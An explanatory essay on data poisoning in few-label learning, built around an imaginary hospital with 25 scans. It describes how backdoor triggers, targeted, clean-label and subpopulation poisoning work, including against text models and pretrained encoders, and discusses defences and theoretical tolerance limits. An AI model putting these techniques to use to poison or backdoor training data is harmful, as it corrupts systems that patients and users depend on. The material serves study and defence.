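# Learning from few labelled examples and the risk of data poisoning

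## Few labels and poisoned data: the basics

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the answers the model should learn to give. Few-shot learning is the attempt to do this with very few examples, often between one and five for each possible answer. Data poisoning means inserting, altering or removing training data to change how the trained model behaves. The two subjects are connected because people who have too few examples of their own usually bring in outside data, labels or a whole model, which an attacker may already have tampered with.

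The running example is an imaginary hospital with 25 labelled scans, five for each of five rare lung conditions. The hospital wants a classifier, a program that names the condition in a new scan.

### Training on 25 scans

A neural network computes its answer from the pixels of a scan by way of a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training runs a scan through the network, compares the output with the label, shifts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks, and repeats this over all the scans many times. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

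L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

Here x is a scan, y is its label, f_θ(x) is the network's answer, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the answer gets further from the label. The sum is over all the labelled examples, so the hospital's sum has 25 terms.

The hospital wants the classifier to work on new patients, so a small sum on the training data is not enough. It therefore measures accuracy on test data, which are labelled scans from other patients that were not used in training. This accuracy can be much lower than accuracy on the training data. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. It gets every training example right but may still do poorly on new ones.

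This failure, called overfitting, occurs when a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. Suppose all five scans of one condition came from a machine that prints a small marker in the corner. A network could classify those five correctly by detecting the marker, and none of the other 20 scans would contradict that rule.

More data would help most, but the hospital has only 25 scans. It can instead start from a network that someone else has already trained for another purpose on a large dataset, such as everyday photographs or scans of common diseases. That earlier training is called pretraining, and continuing it on the hospital's 25 scans is called fine-tuning. Often the hospital leaves most of the pretrained network unchanged and uses it as an encoder, which turns each scan into a list of numbers called features. It then trains only a small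 classifier on those features. With 500 features and five conditions, a linear classifier has about 2,500 weights to set, while the full network may have tens of millions. Researchers call the 25 scans the support set, and they call this kind of task "5-way 5-shot" because it has five classes with five examples each.

### Why labels run short

Papers most often give expert time as the reason labels are scarce. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, a study from a hospital in Heidelberg, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) timed eight radiologists as they labelled written reports on CT examinations for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists filled in 14 fields per report, in a median time of about 40 seconds. Labelling all 2,923 reports would take an average radiologist a projected 32.8 hours and cost €1,229.50 in wages, with the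 cost ranging from €773.50 to €1,688.70 depending on the radiologist.

Copying facts out of a report is one of the faster kinds of labelling. For *PCXR-Copilot* (2026), a project on children's chest radiographs, annotators spent about 257 person-hours tracing the outlines of medical devices, or 15.4 minutes an image, and a second round of checking took another 86 hours. Three-dimensional scans take even longer. According to *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a dataset of liver CT scans, a junior radiologist spent an average of 1.5 hours per case correcting outlines that software had already drawn, and a senior colleague spent half an hour reviewing the result.

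Even so, a shortage of expert time alone would not limit the imaginary hospital to 25 scans. Labelling 25 scans would take 17 minutes at the Heidelberg pace and 50 hours at the liver dataset's pace, which is tedious but possible. Rarity is the harder limit. If the hospital has only ever seen five patients with a condition, more money will not get it a sixth scan. Privacy makes the shortage worse, because a neighbouring hospital may have ten more patients but no permission to share their images. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) list much the same causes (rare diseases, difficult collection, privacy, copyright) and conclude that practitioners who cannot gather enough trusted images will settle for images from sources they do not trust, even knowing the risk.

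Experts' time is also limited, even when there is money to pay them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the National Medical Center in Seoul with two ophthalmologists whose clinical duties left time for eight rounds of labelling. Each round added 50 retinal images to a starting set of 81, and labelling stopped at 481.

### Ways of coping

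There are six common responses to a shortage of labels.

- Reuse a pretrained model. The hospital takes an encoder from elsewhere and fine-tunes it, or a small classifier on top of it, on the 25 scans; *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* links the growth of this practice to the cost of labelling, since outlining one complex tumour by hand can take over an hour.
- Train a model to learn new tasks quickly, which researchers call meta-learning. The developer cuts a large labelled dataset into tens of thousands of small practice tasks and trains the model to do well on each from a handful of examples. The five rare conditions then make up one more small task.
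- Exploit unlabelled data. In semi-supervised learning the model guesses a label for each unlabelled scan and then trains on these pseudo-labels alongside the real ones. As of 2021, Carlini reported, the best methods came within a few percentage points of ordinary training with a hundredth of the labels.
- Choose which examples to label, known as active learning. A first model ranks the unlabelled scans, for instance by how uncertain its predictions are, and the radiologist labels those at the top of the list. In Seoul random choice worked best in the opening round, when the model was still so poor that its confidence scores carried little information.
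- Let another model write the labels. In Heidelberg, language models working alone cut the average cost of the 2,923 reports to €2.60, while the share of reports with every field correct fell from the radiologists' 95.0% to 85.1%.
- Put examples in a prompt. A large language model can take a few labelled examples as part of its input and answer for a new case in the light of them. Its weights stay as they were, so the examples have an effect only while they remain in the prompt.

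Real projects combine these methods. The Seoul detector started from pretrained weights, chose its own candidates for labelling and drafted the outlines that the ophthalmologists then corrected. In Heidelberg, the best method used simple text-matching rules and passed only the fields they could not handle to a language model. It got 98.5% of reports fully correct, but that figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because Fink and colleagues built their answer key from the same rules' output and had radiologists review only the fields that the rules had flagged. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* puts the labelling of 4,200 radiology reports at 63 to 126 hours by hand, against an extrapolated US$76 for a commercial language model. Hospitals that save this way no longer have a person look at every label.

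### What an attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote detection rules for computer worms. The taxonomy sorts later attacks largely by the attacker's goal.

An attacker may want to lower the overall accuracy of the hospital's classifier until it is useless. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Carlini describes a 2008 experiment on spam filters in which changing 1% of the training data reduced accuracy to chance. These attacks tend to be easy to detect because the hospital's ordinary accuracy test will show the damage.

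In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify specific inputs without altering those inputs. For example, the attacker might want the model to diagnose the wrong condition from one specific patient's scan. Accuracy on other patients' scans barely changes, so results on a test set that doesn't contain the targeted scan will look normal.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The corner marker in the overfitting example created a backdoor by accident. An attacker would create one deliberately by adding the marker to a few training scans labelled "condition A", then adding it to any scan they want classified as A. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the scan being classified. Text can also contain triggers. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language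 Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists single words, whole sentences and even a writing style among the triggers that researchers have used against text models.

An attacker with any of these goals may use poison with a wrong label or a right one. A dirty-label poison has a wrong label, such as a scan of condition B marked as A, and a radiologist who looks at it will probably notice the error. A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human reviewer, and the harm comes from small changes to the pixels or from the choice of image. Clean-label attacks are harder to notice, but they usually need more poisoned examples, and *NT-ML* (2025) found them less successful in its tests. Researchers study them anyway because many attackers can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software assigns the label. Nearly all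 research on targeted poisoning concerns clean labels, because the attack is easy for someone who controls the labels and often takes only a few mislabelled examples.

An attacker's options depend on how the hospital made up for its shortage of labelled scans. Someone who bribes an annotator or tampers with the model that writes the labels can corrupt the labels. Someone who uploads images to a website from which the hospital collects unlabelled scans can poison the unlabelled pool. Checking every image in that pool would defend against this, but as Carlini observes, it would also remove the reason for using unlabelled data. A third party who publishes a pretrained model can poison its training data or edit its weights directly, and *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, also lists malicious training code. The support set is also exposed if any of its 25 scans came from a stranger.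 Vassilev and colleagues expect organisations to become more vulnerable as they rely more on pretrained models.

### Measuring an attack

Four numbers recur in the research.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs that carry no trigger. A good backdoor leaves it alone.

Attack success rate has two meanings. For a backdoor, it is the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label, as in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026). For targeted poisoning of a single scan, each trained model gives only one success or failure, so experimenters repeat the whole attack with different targets and report the share of attempts that worked. Backdoor rates also need to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model. If the test set has equal numbers of scans showing each of the five conditions, including A, a perfect unpoisoned model already labels 20% of the scans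 A.

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training set. With M poisoned examples and B clean ones, the rate is M / (B + M). If an attacker alters one of the hospital's 25 scans, the rate is 1/25, or 4%. If the attacker adds a poisoned scan instead, the rate is 1/26, or about 3.8%.

Percentages behave oddly at this size, as a few cases show.

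| What the attacker alters | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Share of each affected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan of one condition | 1 | 4% | 20% |
| One scan of every condition | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| All scans of one condition | 5 | 20% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same count and the same rate, but one attack leaves four sound scans of every condition, while the other leaves no sound scans of one condition. Published figures can mislead in a similar way. In their 2024 experiments on 5-way 5-shot tasks, Liu and colleagues plot several attacks at a "poisoning rate" of 0.2, which means five poisoned images for dirty-label attacks but only one for clean-label attacks. The dirty-label attacks poison one image from each class, or 20% of the set. The clean-label attacks poison one of the five images in the class the attacker is targeting, or 4% of the set.

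An attacker also cannot poison a small set at the low rates that are normal elsewhere. Carlini limits his attacker to less than 1% of the unlabelled data, a ceiling he says the field had used for over ten years. In a pool of 50,000 unlabelled scans, 1% is 500 scans. In the hospital's support set of 25, poisoning a single scan means a rate of 4%, four times that ceiling. Researchers disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their proportion.

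### Scarcity or the remedies for it

Each example carries more weight in a small dataset, but a person can also check every one. At the speed recorded for *PCXR-Copilot*, 5.5 minutes an image, a radiologist could check all 25 scans in a little over two hours. Liu and colleagues point out that victims can easily find and correct wrong labels in so small a set. Such a check would probably catch dirty-label poison but might miss clean-label poison.

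Nobody reads 50,000 unlabelled scans, and nobody can check a pretrained model by looking at its weights. Active learning may also let poison in, even though a human assigns the labels. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) treats the choice of which examples to label as an entry point. The annotator gives a poisoned image its correct label and so approves it for training. On this view, the 25 labelled scans are the best-guarded part of the system, and the danger comes from everything the hospital added to them.

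The risk of data poisoning may rise because labels are scarce or because of the methods people use to cope with that scarcity. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that vary the number of clean labels while keeping the learning method fixed, and others that vary the method while keeping the labels fixed.

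## How far one training example can move a model

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows the effect of the number of labels when the learning method stays fixed. It takes one measurement from each scan, averages it over the training examples of each class, and assigns a new scan to the class with the nearer average. If class A averages 0 and class B averages 4, the boundary between them is 2.

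Suppose an attacker replaces one class A example at 0 with one at 10, still labelled A. If class A has five examples, its average rises to 2 and the boundary moves from 2 to 3, so the model labels every new scan between 2 and 3 as A instead of B. If class A has 500 examples, its average rises to 0.02 and the boundary moves to 2.01, a hundredth as far.

Shifting one of n examples by a distance d moves the class average by d/n and the boundary by d/(2n). A large n therefore protects the classifier only if d is limited. Shifting one example by 1,000 in a class of 500 moves the average by 2, the same as shifting one by 10 in a class of five. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits d for images, and some training methods cap each example's influence.

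### Leverage

An average gives every example the same weight, but most models do not. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features, and in it some examples count for far more than others. Statisticians measure this with leverage, the amount by which the prediction at an example's own input changes when that example's label changes by one unit. For example i it is

h_i = x_iᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i

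where X is a table with one row of features per example and x_i is the row for example i, written as a column. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the prediction simply equals the label, whatever the other examples are.

When a straight line is fitted to five examples with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, their leverages are 0.38, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.92. Raising the last example's label by one unit raises the line at that point by 0.92, because there are no nearby examples to constrain it.

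Those five leverages sum to 2, the number of parameters in the line (a slope and an intercept). In general, leverages sum to the number of fitted parameters, p, provided the data determine all of them. This is because the predictions are Sy, where y is the list of labels and S = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the leverages are the diagonal entries of S. Moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end doesn't change the sum of its diagonal, so the leverages have the same sum as the diagonal of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX. That matrix is the p-by-p identity, so the sum is p, and the average leverage over n examples is p/n. A class average has one fitted parameter, so each example has leverage 1/n, which gives the 1/5 and 1/500 in the opening example.

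The imaginary hospital has 500 features and 25 scans, so p exceeds n and XᵀX has no inverse. Unless one scan's features are an exact linear combination of the others', infinitely many settings of the weights fit any 25 labels perfectly, and every leverage is 1. A poisoned label then completely determines the prediction on its own scan. Its effect on the prediction for a new patient's scan depends on which perfect fit training produces and how closely the two scans' features align.

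Regularisation changes this count. It adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² for large weights to the training loss, and the leverages then sum to

Σ d_j² / (d_j² + λ)

where d_j² measures how far the training examples extend in the j-th independent direction. Each direction now counts as a fraction of a parameter. If all 25 of the hospital's directions had d_j² equal to λ, each would count as one half and the average leverage would fall from 1 to 0.5. The price is that the model also follows the honest labels less closely.

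A frozen encoder cuts the number of fitted weights to about 2,500, still far more than 25 scans can determine without regularisation. The encoder also sets which examples are outliers, because the classifier receives only the encoder's features. Koh and Liang (2017) exploited this in an attack described in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, a pretrained image classifier, and trained the top layer on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. It classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of those 591, they tried to flip the answer by altering a single training photograph, and succeeded for 335 (57%). When they altered two training photographs for each test photograph, they flipped 77%, and with ten they flipped all but one.

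The alterations were too small to see. In pixels they came to less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the encoder's features they were about as large as that distance, which gave the attacker a large d. Koh and Liang gave the attacker every advantage, including access to the encoder, the training set and the target photograph. They expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

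### Estimating the effect without retraining

The exact way to find out what an example does is to train the model twice, with and without it. Koh and Liang instead used an influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. For a training example z and a test example z_test, it gives

change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

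The term ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, a list of how fast that loss changes as each weight changes. It tends to be large when the model fits z badly, as with outliers and wrong labels.

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves upward as the weights shift in each direction. Koh and Liang say its inverse measures the other points' "resistance". If a shift would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, H is large in that direction, H⁻¹ is small, and z has little effect. The test gradient, ∇L(z_test), converts the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on the test example.

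The factor 1/n appears because training minimises the average loss, and each example contributes 1/n of its own loss to that average. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing z changes this sum by an amount of size (1/n)∇L(z), and the model's weights move by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z) to bring it back to zero. If the final result is positive, removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helping.

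We can check this with the class-average example. If the loss is half the squared distance, H is 1. The poisoned class of five has an average of 2, so the formula predicts that removing the poison will shift the average by (2 − 10)/5 = −1.6. The true shift is −2, so the error is 20%. In the class of 500, the formula predicts −0.01996 and the true shift is −0.02, an error of 0.2%.

For linear regression, the estimated shift in the weights is exactly the true shift multiplied by one minus the example's leverage. For the example above with leverage 0.92, the formula captures only 8% of the true shift. It therefore understates the danger most in tiny datasets, where single examples matter most. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) builds on a better approximation, known since at least 1981, which calculates a separate step for each example from the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples.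 The method adds up these steps to estimate the effect of removing a whole group.

### How well the estimates hold up

In Koh and Liang's own tests, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a linear classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, Koh and Liang restarted the network from its trained weights after each removal, which avoids much of the randomness of training from scratch.

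Deep networks violate the formula's assumption that the loss is shaped like a bowl with the trained weights at the bottom. Their loss can be flat in some directions and curve downward in others, and developers rarely train until the weights settle. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes the mismatch between the formula's estimates and the results of retraining to this assumption. The usual fix adds a constant to the curvature so that H has a usable inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that with such fixes the formula estimates something other than the effect of removing an example.

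Randomness in training can also hide the effect of one example. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the whole spread of models that many runs would produce. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so an audit based on averages would have missed it. They also partly defend influence functions, proving that the formula approximates the result of tracing an example's effect step by step through a long training run. The proof relies on some assumptions, but a bowl-shaped loss is not one of them.

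Experimental results are mixed. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget training data, reports that Basu and colleagues found influence-function estimates often brittle, with accuracy depending on a network's depth, width and regularisation. In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments), with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether influence functions traced those answers back to the removed sentences.

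For one pattern ("There are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten training sentences ranked most influential were of the right kind, compared with only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. A plain keyword search found the reflexives every time. Some of the apparent misses were reasonable, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn the reflexive. The experiment tests only whether the formula finds the relevant kind of data. To assess the risk of poisoning, we need to know whether it also gets the size of one example's effect right, which is a harder question.

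### Scarcity inside a large dataset

A large dataset can still contain few examples of some groups. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier on about 20,000 records of diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were under ten years old, and three of those had been readmitted. They deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been.

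The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of them, each of the four children left in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. One of the 127 features recorded whether a patient was a child, and only these four training patients were children, so the other patients did not constrain that feature's weight. In a linear regression on the same records, each of the four would have a leverage of at least 1/4, compared with an average of about 0.006.

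Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how common this dependence is in image datasets. They define the memorisation of a training example as

Pr[model trained with it labels it correctly] − Pr[model trained without it labels it correctly]

If 95% of the models trained with a scan label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.75. Making the same comparison with how often the models label a test example correctly gives the scan's influence on that test example. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not.

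About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, so memorising them had been useful. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, for which the presence of a memorised training image of the same class raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had an effect that large.

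Some of the most memorised images were unusual but correctly labelled, and others were mislabelled. Feldman theorises that a learner often cannot tell these apart. A scan that looks like nothing else in the dataset may be the only example of a rare condition or a mistake, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to get rare conditions right. The same ability to memorise single examples would let one poisoned scan influence the model, although Feldman and Zhang did not add poisoned examples to their data.

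As a shortcut, they also trained one network on all the data, froze it, and retrained only its last layer on the random portions. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers. The result offers only limited reassurance to a hospital that trains only a last layer, because the frozen network in the experiment had already been trained on every example, while the hospital's encoder was never trained on the 25 scans.

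### Poisoning a subgroup

If a model's accuracy on a rare group depends on a few examples, that accuracy should be easy to damage by poisoning. Subpopulation poisoning tests this idea, with an attacker trying to make the model fail on one group, such as patients under age ten, while leaving it accurate on everyone else.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 such experiments on census-style records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. They switched the labels of some of the group's training examples and measured the drop in accuracy on new members of the group. With two switched labels for every clean one, the drop was 89% larger for the largest models than for the smallest on the records, 45% larger on the comments and 22% larger on the photographs. With equal numbers of switched and clean labels, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero. Larger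 models were therefore more vulnerable overall, but only slightly so on photographs.

The size of the group mattered more. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on the comments, in percentage points, when there were two switched labels for every clean one. BERT is a family of language models, and the columns run from the smallest model to the largest.

| Training examples in the group | BERT Tiny | BERT Small | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
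|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27 | 52 | 61 | 58 |
| Over 5,000 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

The smallest groups were the hardest to poison, even with two thirds of their labels wrong. This result fits poorly with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion, which stresses the danger to underrepresented groups. Part of the explanation is that the number of switched labels grew with the size of the group, from about 209 in a group of 314 comments to about 3,694 in a group of 5,541. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the models did not extend the wrong label from a small group's poisoned comments to new comments in that group. This is compatible with Feldman and Zhang's findings, because a network can memorise the wrong label for one comment without applying it to another that merely mentions the same religion.

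*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* used a different design, in which the attacker adds poisoned examples until a linear classifier misclassifies at least half of a target group. On census records, the attack needed 1,490 poisoned examples for people who had never married but only 281 for divorced people in craft and repair jobs. The unpoisoned model classified both groups perfectly. Across the study's artificial two-feature datasets, a group's size was not clearly correlated with how hard it was to attack.

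A group's position within its class mattered more. A group at the edge was easy to poison, but one in the middle was surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours, and one such group took more than 800 poisoned examples to misclassify. The attack was difficult when misclassifying the group also meant misclassifying many of its neighbours. The Hessian in the influence formula measures this same resistance.

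### What makes a backdoor quick to learn

A backdoor trigger avoids most of that resistance. If no clean scan contains the corner marker, the model can learn to associate the marker with condition A without making its predictions on clean scans worse.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied how quickly a model makes this connection. They trained classifiers to minimise

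L(clean examples) + β L(poisoned examples) + λ Ω(θ)

where Ω(θ) is a penalty on large weights, and raised β from 0, which ignores the poison, to 1, which gives it full weight. Plotting the loss on test images that carry the trigger against β gives a backdoor learning curve. A curve that drops steeply near β = 0 means that the model picks up the backdoor even when the poison counts for very little. The slope at that point is the sum of the influences of all the poisoned examples on all the triggered test images.

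A higher poisoning rate, a larger or more visible trigger, and a more flexible model made the curve steeper. Strong regularisation flattened it. With some settings, the simpler classifiers stayed accurate on clean images and mostly failed to learn the backdoor, but a larger trigger left fewer such settings. Each of these classifiers had 1,500 training examples. A hospital with 25 scans may not be able to regularise as strongly before its model becomes less accurate on real patients.

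Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained image networks on ten classes of photographs. At a 5% poisoning rate, after ten passes through the data, the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered test images in ResNet18 and 72% in the larger ResNet50. After 50 passes the figures were 53% and 81%. At a 15% poisoning rate, all the success rates were between 88% and 95%. Clean accuracy was above 95% throughout. The slope was of little use for these networks because the influence formula is unstable for them, and the researchers' substitute was above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 in every case, even though attack success rates differed widely.

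### Why an example has no fixed effect

All these measures depend on which other examples are in the training set. In the straight-line example, the point at 10 has a leverage of 0.92. Adding a second point at 10 lowers the leverage of each to 0.48. If both have the same wrong label, removing either one changes the line there fairly little, because the other still pulls it toward that label. An attacker who plants near-duplicates can therefore make each poisoned example look less important than the group is. Feldman and Zhang's method reduces this problem by averaging over thousands of random subsets of the data, some of which leave out both copies, but that takes thousands of training runs.

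The clean examples matter just as much. In 2023, Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran the best known attacks on overall accuracy against linear classifiers, using poison equal to 3% of the clean data (*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*). The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for certain pairs of handwritten digits, by about 9 for the photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 for a set of emails. Classifiers with a low error rate before the attack can still be vulnerable. When the researchers removed the emails closest to the decision boundary, the classifier started with the lowest error of any dataset they tested, but the attack still added more than 30 points.

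Their analysis attributes the differences to how far apart the classes lie, how much each class spreads out, and how extreme a poisoned example the attacker can submit. The class-average example behaves the same way. If class B averaged 40 instead of 4, the poisoned example at 10 would still move the boundary by one unit, from 20 to 21, but no diagnosis would change because no scans fall in that range. Adding clean data can also help the attacker in some settings. Any general limit on how much poison a learner can tolerate must therefore account for how hard the clean task is.

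## How many poisoned examples a learner can tolerate in theory

The oldest general limit depends only on the accuracy the learner must reach. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once an attacker controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 10%, that share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. The limit applies to almost any classification task, however many examples the learner collects and however much computing power it has.

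### Two rules that fit the same data

A simplified version of the proof uses two diagnostic rules that disagree only on scans with a certain shadow, which make up a tenth of all scans. One rule assigns these scans to condition A and the other to condition B. A hospital collects 1,000 unpoisoned scans, of which 100 show the shadow.

If A is correct, those 100 scans carry the label A, and the attacker adds 100 more scans with the shadow labelled B. If B is correct, those 100 scans carry the label B, and the attacker adds 100 labelled A. The hospital ends up with the same 1,100 examples in both cases, so no analysis of the data can reveal which rule is right. If the hospital chooses the wrong rule, its classifier misdiagnoses 10% of patients. The poisoned share is 100/1,100, which is exactly the limit. Collecting ten times as many scans doesn't help if the attacker also adds ten times as many.

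Random mistakes do much less harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy even when nearly half of all labels flip at random. Random flips leave correct labels in the majority for every kind of scan, whereas an attacker can concentrate all the wrong labels on scans with the shadow.

A classifier can halve the error by tossing a coin for each scan with the shadow. It then misdiagnoses half of those scans, or 5% of all patients, whichever rule is correct. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that learners can achieve this halved error in general with a reasonable number of examples, which had been an open question since 1999. A stronger attacker inspects the honest dataset before overwriting a share η of it. Against this attacker, the lowest error a learner can guarantee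 is 2η if the classifier must always give the same answer for the same input, and 1.5η if it may randomise.

The size of the dataset determines how close a learner can get to the 1993 limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner needs at least the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, where Δ is the gap between the poisoned share and ε/(1 + ε). The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules that call a scan abnormal when one measurement exceeds a threshold have d = 1, while linear classifiers on 500 features have d = 501.

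With ε at 10% and d = 1, the expression gives 60 examples when 4.1% of the data is poisoned and 1,100 when 8.1% is. The constant factors are unknown, but a hospital with 25 scans is unlikely to withstand a poisoning rate close to 9.1%.

Tolerance falls further when the learner has examples of only one class. Kearns and Li considered rules that require some findings to be present and others absent. If the learner sees only positive examples, the tolerable share of poisoned examples is below ε/(m − 1) for m findings. With 21 findings and ε at 10%, it is below 0.5%.

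### Attacks aimed at one input

The 1993 limit concerns the average error over all patients. An attacker who cares about one patient can concentrate the poison on the examples that matter for that patient's scan. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows the test input before replacing some of the training examples. They proved that learning remains possible if the poisoned share of the dataset shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If the share stays fixed, the attacker can push the error up to 100% on some tasks.

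Their simplest defence trains on only √(m/b) randomly chosen examples. The chance that these include any poison is at most √(b/m), provided the attacker cannot predict which examples the learner will pick. With 100 poisoned examples in a million, the learner trains on 100 examples and has at most a 1% chance of including poison. With one poisoned scan among the hospital's 25, it would train on five scans and have a 20% chance of including the poisoned one. Five random scans would also rarely cover all five conditions.

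In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) calculated the lowest error a learner can guarantee when an attacker can replace a fixed share η of the training examples. If one of the available rules is perfectly accurate, this error is on the order of dη on the hardest tasks, where d is the VC dimension of the set of rules, a measure of its complexity.

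An example shows where the extra factor d comes from. Suppose there are ten unrelated rare appearances, each found in 1% of scans, and the attacker can replace 1% of the training set. The attacker can then replace every example of the appearance the chosen patient has, leaving the learner no honest example of it. The attacker cannot do this to all ten appearances at once, but any patient with one of them could be the target, so 10% of patients are exposed.

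Replacing one of the hospital's scans makes η = 4%, so dη reaches 1 at d = 25. A linear classifier on 500 features has a much larger d, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Classifying real scans may be much less vulnerable to poisoning than the hardest task that linear rules can express, particularly if the encoder separates the conditions well.

The limits are worse when no rule is perfect, such as when experts disagree about similar scans. Suppose that one kind of scan shows condition A about half the time. A learner without randomness must switch its answer from B to A once enough of the labels are A. When the count is near that threshold, the attacker can produce whichever answer is wrong for the chosen patient by altering only a few examples. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any such learner to make at least about twice as many errors as the best available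 rule.

A randomised learner avoids the sharp switch because its chance of answering A can rise gradually with the tally. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that such a learner can keep its extra error over the best rule to about √(dη), and that no learner can do substantially better. With d = 1 and 1% poison, the extra error is about 10%, compared with 1% when a perfect rule exists. More data does not reliably reduce it below this level if the poisoned share stays the same.

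In the same setting without poison, n clean examples give a worst-case extra error of about √(d/n). The two expressions are equal when n = 1/η. By this measure, a learner with 1% poison does about as badly as one with only 100 clean examples, however large the poisoned dataset is.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that this exchange between poison and clean data holds for any classification task. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N.

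The formal version of the conjecture concerns one test input and its most likely label. Here n is the size of the smallest clean training set from which some learner gives that label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on N examples, an attacker can lower the probability of that label to that of a random guess by inserting and removing, on average, on the order of N/n examples. Intuitively, if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average.

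Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for the easiest kind of classification, in which a perfect encoder has already sorted the scans into k clusters, one for each condition. The learner only has to match each cluster to its label.

Without poison, this takes on the order of k examples, because the learner needs to see a labelled scan from the patient's cluster and each random scan has a 1/k chance of coming from it. With k = 5, five random scans have a 67% chance of including one from that cluster. An attacker can defeat the learner by swapping two labels, A and B, wherever they occur. Each label appears on about N/k examples, so the swap changes about 2N/k of them. A learner that gets its labels from the data will then swap its answers too. The proof excludes learners that ignore the data, since poisoning cannot affect a program that always answers A.

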